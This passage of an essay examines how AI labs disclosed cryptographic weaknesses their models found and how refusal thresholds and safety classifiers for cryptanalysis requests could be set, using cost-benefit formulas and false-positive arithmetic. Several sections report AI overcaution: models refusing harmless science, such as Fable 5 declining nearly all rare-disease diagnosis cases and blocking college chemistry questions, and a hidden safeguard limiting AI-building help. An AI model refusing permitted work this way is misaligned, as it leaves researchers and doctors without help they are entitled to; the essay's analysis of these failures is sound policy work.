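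The two months of secrecy probably protected nobody, since no existing machine could have run the circuits. They also did little harm, because defenders had the number they needed from the first day. Google's approach would have helped only if the circuits had stayed secret until someone built a quantum computer large enough to run them.

### What the December warning gained and cost

Google named its target and supported its figures, withholding only the method. In December, the NSA and the companies did not disclose the method, which cryptography was affected or what resources an attack would require, and they offered the public no proof.

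The companies and the Trump administration had discussed the problem privately since the summer, and VandeHei reports that it stayed secret for months while they said nothing publicly. Rumours spread in late November. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk came from people misreading the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that the laboratories were holding back discoveries. The *New York Times* named elliptic curves only five days after the NSA's warning. According to Tangermann, it also reported that the weakness affects only a "weaker version" of them.

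The warning does seem to have made people hurry. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*, lists several new dates:

- Cloudflare moved its target for completing the migration from 2029 to 2027.
- Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites, aims to offer quantum-resistant ones from early February.
- On 15 March Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one common type of elliptic-curve key when a certificate issuer uses it.

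A deadline for one type of key also invites outsiders to guess why it was set, whether or not the deadline is related to the findings. It is difficult to fix a weakness in public without giving clues about it, as the NSA found with its hash function.

The vagueness also did harm. The day after the warning, Tangermann (2026) published an article headlined *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, although he wrote in it that no AI company had publicly announced such a breakthrough. Investors sold cryptocurrencies and bought shares in cybersecurity companies, and according to Caputo and colleagues, even experts struggled to tell how severe the threat was. In *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is*, the South African columnist Ivo Vegter (2026) faulted the laboratories' handling of the matter, called the scare overblown, and worried more about the NSA's push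 to control research.

A proof like Google's would have reduced the rumours, but the companies would have had to name the cryptography, because readers can't check a proof without knowing what it is supposed to prove. They could instead have let a few outside cryptographers examine the work in confidence and vouch for it publicly, as Anthropic had done with its lattice papers weeks earlier.

Whether a warning about a weakness helps depends on how much it speeds up the migration and how much it speeds up an adversary's search for the weakness. If an adversary finds the weakness before the migration is over, the exposure lasts from then until the migration ends.

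| What the discoverer tells the public | Migration finishes after | Adversary succeeds after | Exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| That a weakness exists | 5 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| Which method it affects | 4 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| How the attack works | 4 years | At once | 4 years |

A warning is worth giving if it saves the defenders more time than it saves the adversary. In the second row, it saves the defenders four years and the adversary two. If the same warning had let the adversary succeed after one year, people would have been exposed for four years, and silence would have been better.

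There is a strong case for withholding the attack method, because engineers can install ML-KEM without knowing how to attack the system it replaces. The case for withholding the name of the vulnerable cryptosystem is less clear. An administrator who can replace only a third of a company's systems this year would like to know which are in most danger. Another may have old equipment that can't run post-quantum methods but could switch to a safer older method in the meantime. If the newspaper is right about elliptic curves, official silence no longer hides the name from foreign intelligence services, and mainly affects administrators who won't reorganise a year's work because of an anonymous source.

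The announcement also revealed which two companies hold the secret, which could make them targets for foreign intelligence services. This is a larger-scale version of Gidney's worry about threats from violent attackers.

### Why AI may shorten the lead

IBM and the NSA could keep differential cryptanalysis secret for sixteen years partly because hardly anyone else was studying ciphers. AI in effect adds researchers. A laboratory that hears a rumour of a weakness can set hundreds of agents to work on it the same afternoon. Models have also read far more mathematics than any one person, so they may be quicker to notice that an old theorem applies to a new design, as one turned out to apply to SIKE. Because the leading laboratories build broadly similar models, a flaw that one laboratory's model can find may soon be found by another's. In the benchmark by Fluri and colleagues, for example, two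 models found the same apparently unknown flaw in SpoC.

The most important evidence is that OpenAI reportedly found the weakness behind the December warning within months of Anthropic, though the dates come from unnamed sources. Whether OpenAI found it independently or had a hint, the secret looks hard to keep. But these two companies have some of the strongest models in the world, so the gap between them doesn't show how long a weaker laboratory would need.

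The race to match Google's circuits is better documented, but we can learn less about AI from it than it seems. By Gidney's account, Schrottenloher succeeded by reading Google's earlier papers and combining their ideas, which specialists have always been able to do. Coinlive reported that Sreeram Kannan, the founder of EigenCloud, said two young members of the team had used AI agents to replicate about 80 per cent of Google's result over a weekend. Kannan was launching a public contest on the same problem at the time, and it isn't clear what the 80 per cent measures.

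The open competition described by Long and colleagues is stronger evidence. After beating Google's score, participants lowered their own by another 16 per cent. A separate design needed only 813 logical qubits for the step, compared with 1,175 in Google's smallest. But by then participants could read Schrottenloher's paper, so the competition shows that people with AI agents can improve very quickly on a published idea, not that they can uncover a hidden one as quickly.

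If secrets now last for months rather than years, people who keep one need to plan for when it is no longer secret. Trail of Bits says the usual practice for ordinary software bugs is to publish the details 30 days after a patch becomes available. Babbush and Neven point out that some leading security teams, including Google's Project Zero, set strict deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether or when they will publish.

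A limit of 30 or 90 days from discovery would be far too short for a flaw that nobody can patch. The companies could instead promise to publish once the main browsers no longer accept the affected method, or earlier if someone else finds the flaw. Until they publish, outside cryptographers can't check that the new standards don't share the weakness, which is the claim that matters most to anyone migrating.

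## Who can set the refusal threshold, and how accurately it can be applied

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the weaknesses behind the December warning, but they already decide which questions about cryptography their models will answer. Each decision depends on a refusal threshold, the level of estimated risk above which a model declines. No organisation knows everything needed to choose that level well: what the best models can do, whether a given attack works, how soon a quantum computer could run it, who relies on the cryptographic method it targets, and which adversaries are looking for the same flaw.

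### What each group knows

| Group | What it knows best | What it lacks | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | What their unreleased models can do, and what customers ask for | Specialists in cryptography, and knowledge of adversaries | Customers who meet fewer refusals, and no blame for a disaster |
| Academic cryptographers | Whether an attack works, and how far others might improve it | Access to unreleased models and secret findings | Publications, and a good name for designs they helped to create |
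| Quantum physicists | How quickly hardware and error correction are improving | Expertise in attacks that run on ordinary computers | Funding and investment, if useful machines seem close |
| Standards bodies | Which methods people use, and how long replacing them takes | The strongest models, and sometimes the NSA's reasons | Public confidence in the standards they chose |
| Intelligence agencies | What adversaries can do, and secret results of their own | Freedom to explain their decisions | Flaws that stay open in other countries' systems |

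Developers currently set the threshold because they run the models and see the requests, but they also have to please customers. In early September, while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic released versions of Fable and Mythos that refused less often, and OpenAI kept Astra's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that Anthropic was responding to complaints about refusals. Such complaints are also one of the main ways a developer learns that its filters are blocking the wrong people, so responding to them doesn't show that Anthropic put sales ahead of safety. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had apologised for a hidden safeguard on Fable 5, which limited help with building advanced AI models. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said,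 and the company made the safeguard visible.

Academic cryptographers are better judges of an attack, but their profession has strong views about openness. On the day Anthropic published its lattice papers, Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper Chip, defended the company's research despite disliking much else about the AI industry. "We can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers," Blaze (2026) wrote. A panel of academics would probably let models answer more than a panel of intelligence officers would, even if both agreed on every technical fact. The two panels would disagree about how much an early discovery is worth and how far to trust strangers with one, and expertise in lattices doesn't settle either question.

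Physicists can help with only some of the requests, because their estimates matter a great deal for a new quantum circuit but are irrelevant to an attack on an ordinary computer. NIST could say which designs are in use, which are still candidates, and when a candidate has become too widely used to attack freely. Developers could then measure what their own models add and how often their filters make mistakes, and the agencies could advise them on adversaries. Developers would still make the final decision about each request, but with less guesswork.

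### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

CIRG, the panel that assessed Anthropic's lattice papers, is the nearest thing to an independent referee. It appeared in the last days of November, while rumours about broken encryption were spreading online. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group's website listed 21 members from industry and from universities and research institutions in the United States, Europe and Asia. *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation* (Wheatley, 2026) names Dan Boneh of Stanford, Yael Tauman Kalai and Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins among them.

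The group reviews advances in cryptanalysis. It advises on disclosing a break, notifying those affected, and planning so that systems can survive one. Members serve in a personal capacity. When the group launched, it had not said how it would choose incidents or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority.

Many people first heard of CIRG from Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, who shared its website and then had to explain it was "not an Anthropic group". CIRG's first published assessment was of Anthropic's own results, which the company had chosen to share. It warned that people would probably improve the attack soon, so it doesn't read like a favour to Anthropic. But a panel that depends on companies to bring it discoveries can't review the ones they withhold, and there is no public sign that CIRG has seen the weaknesses behind the December warning.

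Vaikuntanathan, one of the world's leading experts on lattices, could not tell from outside how much truth there was in rumours that AI had broken encryption. On 29 November he told people not to believe unverified claims that it had, saying that some were "blown up, others flat out wrong". That may well have been true of most of them, but three days later the NSA confirmed that AI companies had found real weaknesses in cryptography people were using. Vaikuntanathan also asked researchers to test existing systems with advanced models before attackers did, and to have a "Plan B and Plan C ready".

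CIRG's remit covers discoveries but not chatbot requests, which are harder to judge in some ways. A filter has a few seconds to assess a question that hasn't been answered yet, while the members who saw the lattice papers early had two weeks with finished work. The group could still help developers by writing examples of permitted and forbidden requests, or by checking a sample of the filter's decisions afterwards.

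### Results that people misjudged

In April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a paper describing a fast quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. If the algorithm had worked, it would have badly damaged the theory behind lattice cryptography, although it did not apply at the sizes that ML-KEM uses. Specialists put other work aside to read the paper. Within eight days, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had each found the same error in the algorithm's ninth step, and Chen announced that he did not know how to fix it.

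During those eight days, nobody could say with confidence whether the paper was one of the most important in the field's history or a mistake. Eight days was quick, because the paper was public, it came from a respected researcher, and dozens of experts wanted to know the answer. A filter would have had to allow or refuse help with the same work before anyone had written the ninth step.

Newspapers have exaggerated the threat quantum computers pose to encryption. In December 2022 a team in China posted a paper suggesting that a quantum computer with 372 qubits could break RSA-2048. Alarming articles followed in January, but the team had used ten qubits to factor a 48-bit number, and there was no good reason to expect its method to work on large numbers. In October 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers in Shanghai had used a quantum machine to attack "military-grade"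 encryption. They had factored a 22-bit RSA number, which has at most seven decimal digits and which a phone can factor instantly. RSA-2048 uses a number with 617 digits.

An automatic judge can go wrong in the same way. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an AI-written entry on the July results, *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026). It classed the results as a hazard partly on the grounds that future quantum computers combined with AI could break Bitcoin's cryptography. But the July attacks were on HAWK and a shortened AES, which Bitcoin's signatures don't use, and neither attack needs a quantum computer.

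Experts also miss real dangers. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years, as Anthropic noted, before a model found a much better attack in 60 hours. Officials can also describe the same findings differently on the same day. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) quotes a 2 December notice in which the NSA called the companies' findings "a significant threat". The joint statement of the same day was calmer. A developer using both to set a threshold would have to decide whether a serious threat some years away counts as high risk.

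Keyfactor, a company that sells tools for managing digital certificates, writes in a blog post that "Broken is not a Boolean", meaning that there is rarely a plain yes or no answer to whether a scheme is broken. The post describes a proposed attack to recover secret keys from a post-quantum scheme. Daniel Apon found the attack to be remarkably inefficient.

### What the safety frameworks cover

Developers have written safety frameworks in which they set how capable a model must be before they add stronger protections. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the highest level for hacking ability is Critical. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

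GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was OpenAI's first model to reach that level, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). Like OpenAI's usage policies, the level's definition is about breaking into systems, and it doesn't mention cryptanalysis. A purely mathematical discovery would not clearly meet it, so the rating is a poor guide to how well Astra can break encryption.

OpenAI's main alternative to refusal also fits software better than mathematics. In November the company introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it trained to find exploitable flaws within the scope that the researcher sets. This approach works for a bank's servers but not for RSA, because RSA has no owner.

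The frameworks do contain one idea that a threshold for cryptanalysis also needs. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both consider uplift, meaning they compare a model's help with what people could do using existing tools.

### A rule for deciding

A model should refuse a request when the harm it can expect to prevent is greater than the good it gives up:

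refuse if p × u × h > b

Here p is the chance that the person means to misuse the answer, u is the uplift, h is the harm if an attack succeeds, and b is the average benefit lost by refusing. The uplift has to account for the other models, textbooks and software the person could use. Harm and benefit have to be in the same units, which in practice means assigning a monetary value to things that have no market price.

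Suppose one person in a thousand who asks for a certain kind of help is malicious, a successful attack would cost $100 billion, and refusing costs the average user $1,000 in lost work. If the model raises a malicious user's chance of success by one in 10,000, the expected harm is $10,000 per request, and the model should refuse. If it raises the chance by one in a million, the expected harm is $100, and it should answer. All these figures are invented, but the uncertainty is realistic, because nobody could say today which of the two increases is closer to the truth.

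| Term | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Chance of misuse (p) | No published figure for cryptanalysis |
| Uplift (u) | No controlled trial; some evidence from benchmarks and individual successes |
| Harm (h) | No agreed estimate; it depends on the method, the cost of the attack and how far the migration has got |
| Benefit lost (b) | Rates of mistaken refusal in other sciences, but not what those refusals cost |

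Li and colleagues came close to measuring part of this rule. They scored AI answers to dangerous scientific questions in 12 fields, including physics and computer science, with the formula

score = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the severity of the hazard, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. E is how easily someone could carry out the instructions, and N is how much the answer adds to what is publicly available. Both E and N range from 1 to 4.

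Three doctoral researchers in relevant fields rated answers to 173 questions, spending almost an hour and a half on each. Their agreement on a single mark for overall harm was 0.568, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 0.832 when the team combined their separate marks with the formula. Some of that rise is automatic, because H is the same for every rater. But agreement was also high on E alone (0.811) and N alone (0.768), so asking experts separate questions seems to help. Separate questions would probably also help a committee agree on what counts as a dangerous request about encryption.

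The formula is less suitable as a refusal rule. It adds E and N, so a clear and complete answer that anyone could find in a textbook (E = 4, N = 1) still scores five-eighths of the maximum for its topic. Under the rule above, an answer with no uplift causes no expected harm, however clear it is. The formula also leaves out the benefit of answering and the chance of misuse. It measures how bad an answer could be if someone misused it, but most people who ask would not.

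### Why almost every block could be a mistake

Anthropic expects its December filters to affect fewer than 0.006 per cent of sessions on Opus. That is at most 60 sessions in a million. Suppose that one session in a million is a real attempt to develop a forbidden attack (an invented figure, since nobody has published one), and that the filters catch it. If they block 60 sessions, the other 59 are false positives, permitted requests that a safeguard blocks by mistake:

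59 ÷ 60 = 98.3 per cent

Nearly all the blocks would be mistakes because real attempts are so rare, not because the filters were badly made. The filters would let through 99.994 per cent of permitted sessions and catch every real attempt.

The rule forbids the work whatever its purpose, so a block can be correct under the rule and still stop someone harmless. If 30 sessions in a million were forbidden work, half of the 60 blocks would be correct, but most of those 30 people might be mathematicians who planned to publish.

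Whether 59 false positives are worth accepting to catch one real attempt depends on how much harm the attack would do. If each false positive costs someone $100 in wasted time, the total is $5,900. For an attack that would do $100 billion of harm, the filters are worthwhile if stopping the real attempt lowers its chance of success by only about six in 100 million. If each false positive instead costs a researcher $10,000 of lost work, the required reduction is still only about six in a million. For an attack that would do only $10,000 of harm, such as using a well-known method against one neglected server, the filters would have to cut the chance of success by 59 percentage points to be worthwhile, even at $100 per false positive. The calculation therefore supports filters aimed at new attacks on widely used methods, but hardly ever filters aimed at known attacks.

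If h is large enough, the rule can justify almost any refusal, so anyone who relies on it should have to give evidence that the uplift is more than a theoretical possibility. The benefit lost can also be enormous. If one of the 59 people would have found a serious flaw in ML-KEM and reported it while companies were still installing it, blocking that person might do more harm than the filters ever prevent.

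The harm from a mistaken refusal also depends on where it happens. When OpenAI released Astra, it warned that its safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the flagged action, but in the API the task stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A company whose agent stops overnight, halfway through replacing its cryptographic keys, may have a bigger problem than a student who can rephrase a refused question.

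An average over all sessions doesn't show which users are blocked. If 100 sessions in a million involve advanced cryptography or related mathematics (another invented figure), and all 60 blocks occur in those sessions, people in those fields would lose more than half their sessions. Anthropic gave no figure for Fable or Mythos, whose users may well include more researchers.

Anthropic could measure the share of blocks that are mistakes without revealing anything about the attacks. If CIRG's members, or other cryptographers bound to confidentiality, reviewed a random sample of 300 blocked sessions, they could estimate that share to within about six percentage points. They would also need a sample of allowed sessions to learn about missed attempts, which would be much harder to find.

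### How often models refuse harmless science

No one seems to have published a test of mistaken refusals in cryptography. Tests in other sciences give some idea of what can go wrong, but their results go out of date quickly because developers often retune their filters.

Li and colleagues wrote 600 harmless questions that reused the vocabulary of dangerous ones but asked about defence, detection or emergencies. Ordinary models refused between 6.8 and 74.8 per cent of them. The researchers made the wording deliberately difficult, so most scientists would see much lower refusal rates. But defenders' questions about encryption naturally contain words such as "attack", "forge" and "break", so this kind of test is more relevant to cryptographers than it looks.

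*RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on biology, examined whether a refusal rate alone is enough to judge a model. It also used Youden's J, which here would be the percentage of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the percentage of harmless ones it refuses. By Li and colleagues' figures, OpenAI's o3 scores 65 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores minus 20 because it refused harmless questions more often than dangerous ones. But when Sonnet accepted dangerous questions, its answers were less harmful than o3's, averaging 1.98 out of 5 against 3.37. Sonnet's developer could presumably have allowed many more of the harmless questions without much danger.

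In chemistry, *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) found that Muse Spark 1.1 refused almost everything, including benign questions, while DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost nothing. An unsigned and undated test of Fable 5, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, found that the filters blocked 9 of 15 college chemistry questions, including one about how many phases of a mixture can exist together. They blocked none of the 15 questions on computer security or the 15 on high-school mathematics. This is weak evidence that the filters would not block a student who wants to understand RSA, because with only 15 questions per subject the true rate could be as high as one in five, and the test came before the December filters.

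A larger result comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent when another Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 55.56 per cent when refusals counted as failures. The difference is about 74 questions. Only 19 of the 198 are about biology, so more than 50 of those 74 must have been in chemistry or physics.

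The worst figures are from medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 refused between 8.0 and 99.4 per cent of questions, depending on the test. It refused 1,115 of 1,122 rare-disease diagnosis cases, while two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused none. Rewording the request more neutrally got answers in only 9.3 per cent of the refused cases. A doctor who treats children with rare metabolic disorders would have found the model nearly useless for diagnosis, even if most other customers never saw a refusal.

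Anthropic reduced the problem fairly quickly. On 7 August it announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that a change to the filters had cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. By September it listed biology and two other categories, neither of them cybersecurity, among those with its lowest false-positive rates.

A threshold that is wrong on the first day can therefore be much better two months later if the people it affects complain and the developer has tests to measure improvement. Biologists have such tests, including *BioTIER* (2026), which scores models for refusing both too much and too little. Cryptographers could build their own from pairs of requests with nearly identical wording, one permitted and one forbidden. But there are far fewer cryptographers than doctors, so a developer would probably hear fewer complaints and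 might take longer to notice a fault.

### Where mathematics and code-breaking overlap

The hardest requests for a filter to classify may be those from mathematicians with no interest in encryption, because a number theorist's question about elliptic curves can look very much like the start of an attack. Pure mathematicians studied these curves long before anyone used them to protect messages, and Andrew Wiles relied on them in the 1990s to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

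A connection with prime numbers doesn't make a result dangerous. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the primes are distributed. Wheatley reports that AI's successes in mathematics, including this one, helped rumours about broken encryption spread. But the hypothesis doesn't provide a way to factor a particular number, and most mathematicians had long assumed it was true.

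In computational complexity, the same research can lead to either a defence or an attack. Someone who wants to prove that a problem has no fast solution has to study the best solutions anyone might find. If the proof fails, the reason may be that a fast solution exists. Neither the mathematician nor the model can predict the outcome, so a filter that blocks only clear signs of an attack may act too late, and one that blocks the work from the start will stop a lot of ordinary mathematics.

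A mathematical result can predate the system it later helps to break. The theorem that Castryck and Decru used to break SIKE appeared in 1997, fourteen years before the method behind SIKE. No expert panel could have identified it as a risk then, and refusing to help with it would have held back geometry without protecting anyone. It is reasonable for a filter to check whether a request aims at a fast general method for factoring or discrete logarithms, but not useful for it to check whether a theorem might one day help someone find one.

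### Five requests

The ratings below are rough judgements, because nobody has measured most of the terms.

| Request | Chance of misuse | Uplift | Harm if an attack succeeds | Benefit lost by refusing | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks how Shor's algorithm works | Very low | Almost none | Severe, but only with a machine nobody has shown | Moderate, for very many people | Answer |
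| An administrator asks how to find servers with old RSA keys | Low | Almost none | Limited to one organisation | High | Answer |
| A physicist asks for a better error-correcting code | Very low | Small, and years away | Severe | High | Answer |
| A cryptographer asks for a new attack on a candidate or shortened cipher | Low | Possibly large | Small while nobody relies on the design | High | Answer, if the person will report a serious flaw |
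| Someone asks for a new attack on a deployed cipher | Unknown | Possibly large with the best models | Severe | Low for most people, high for a few | Refuse |

The results for the student and the administrator stay the same under almost any plausible figures. Even if one administrator in ten were an intruder, the model's help would add almost nothing to what free scanning tools already provide. The result for the physicist is less certain, because a better code helps quantum attacks as much as peaceful uses, but physicists usually publish such codes anyway.

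For a candidate cipher, the answer depends on how widely the cipher is used, which changes over time. Attacking ML-KEM in 2020 helped NIST and endangered nobody. In 2026 it still helps NIST, but a growing share of the world's traffic relies on ML-KEM being secure. A developer would have to move each design from one row of the table to another as people adopt it, preferably on a date that NIST or CIRG had recommended and published.

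Refusing to attack a deployed cipher makes sense only for models that might succeed, which is presumably why Anthropic runs its new filters on only three models. As models improve, more of them will need the filters, and to know which ones do, a developer has to test each model on cryptanalysis before release.

The hardest part of applying the threshold accurately is telling the last two requests apart. Requests to attack seven rounds of AES and all ten may differ by a single number, and their wording won't reliably show where a project is going. For this small group of requests, knowing who is asking and whom they have agreed to tell would help more than the wording.
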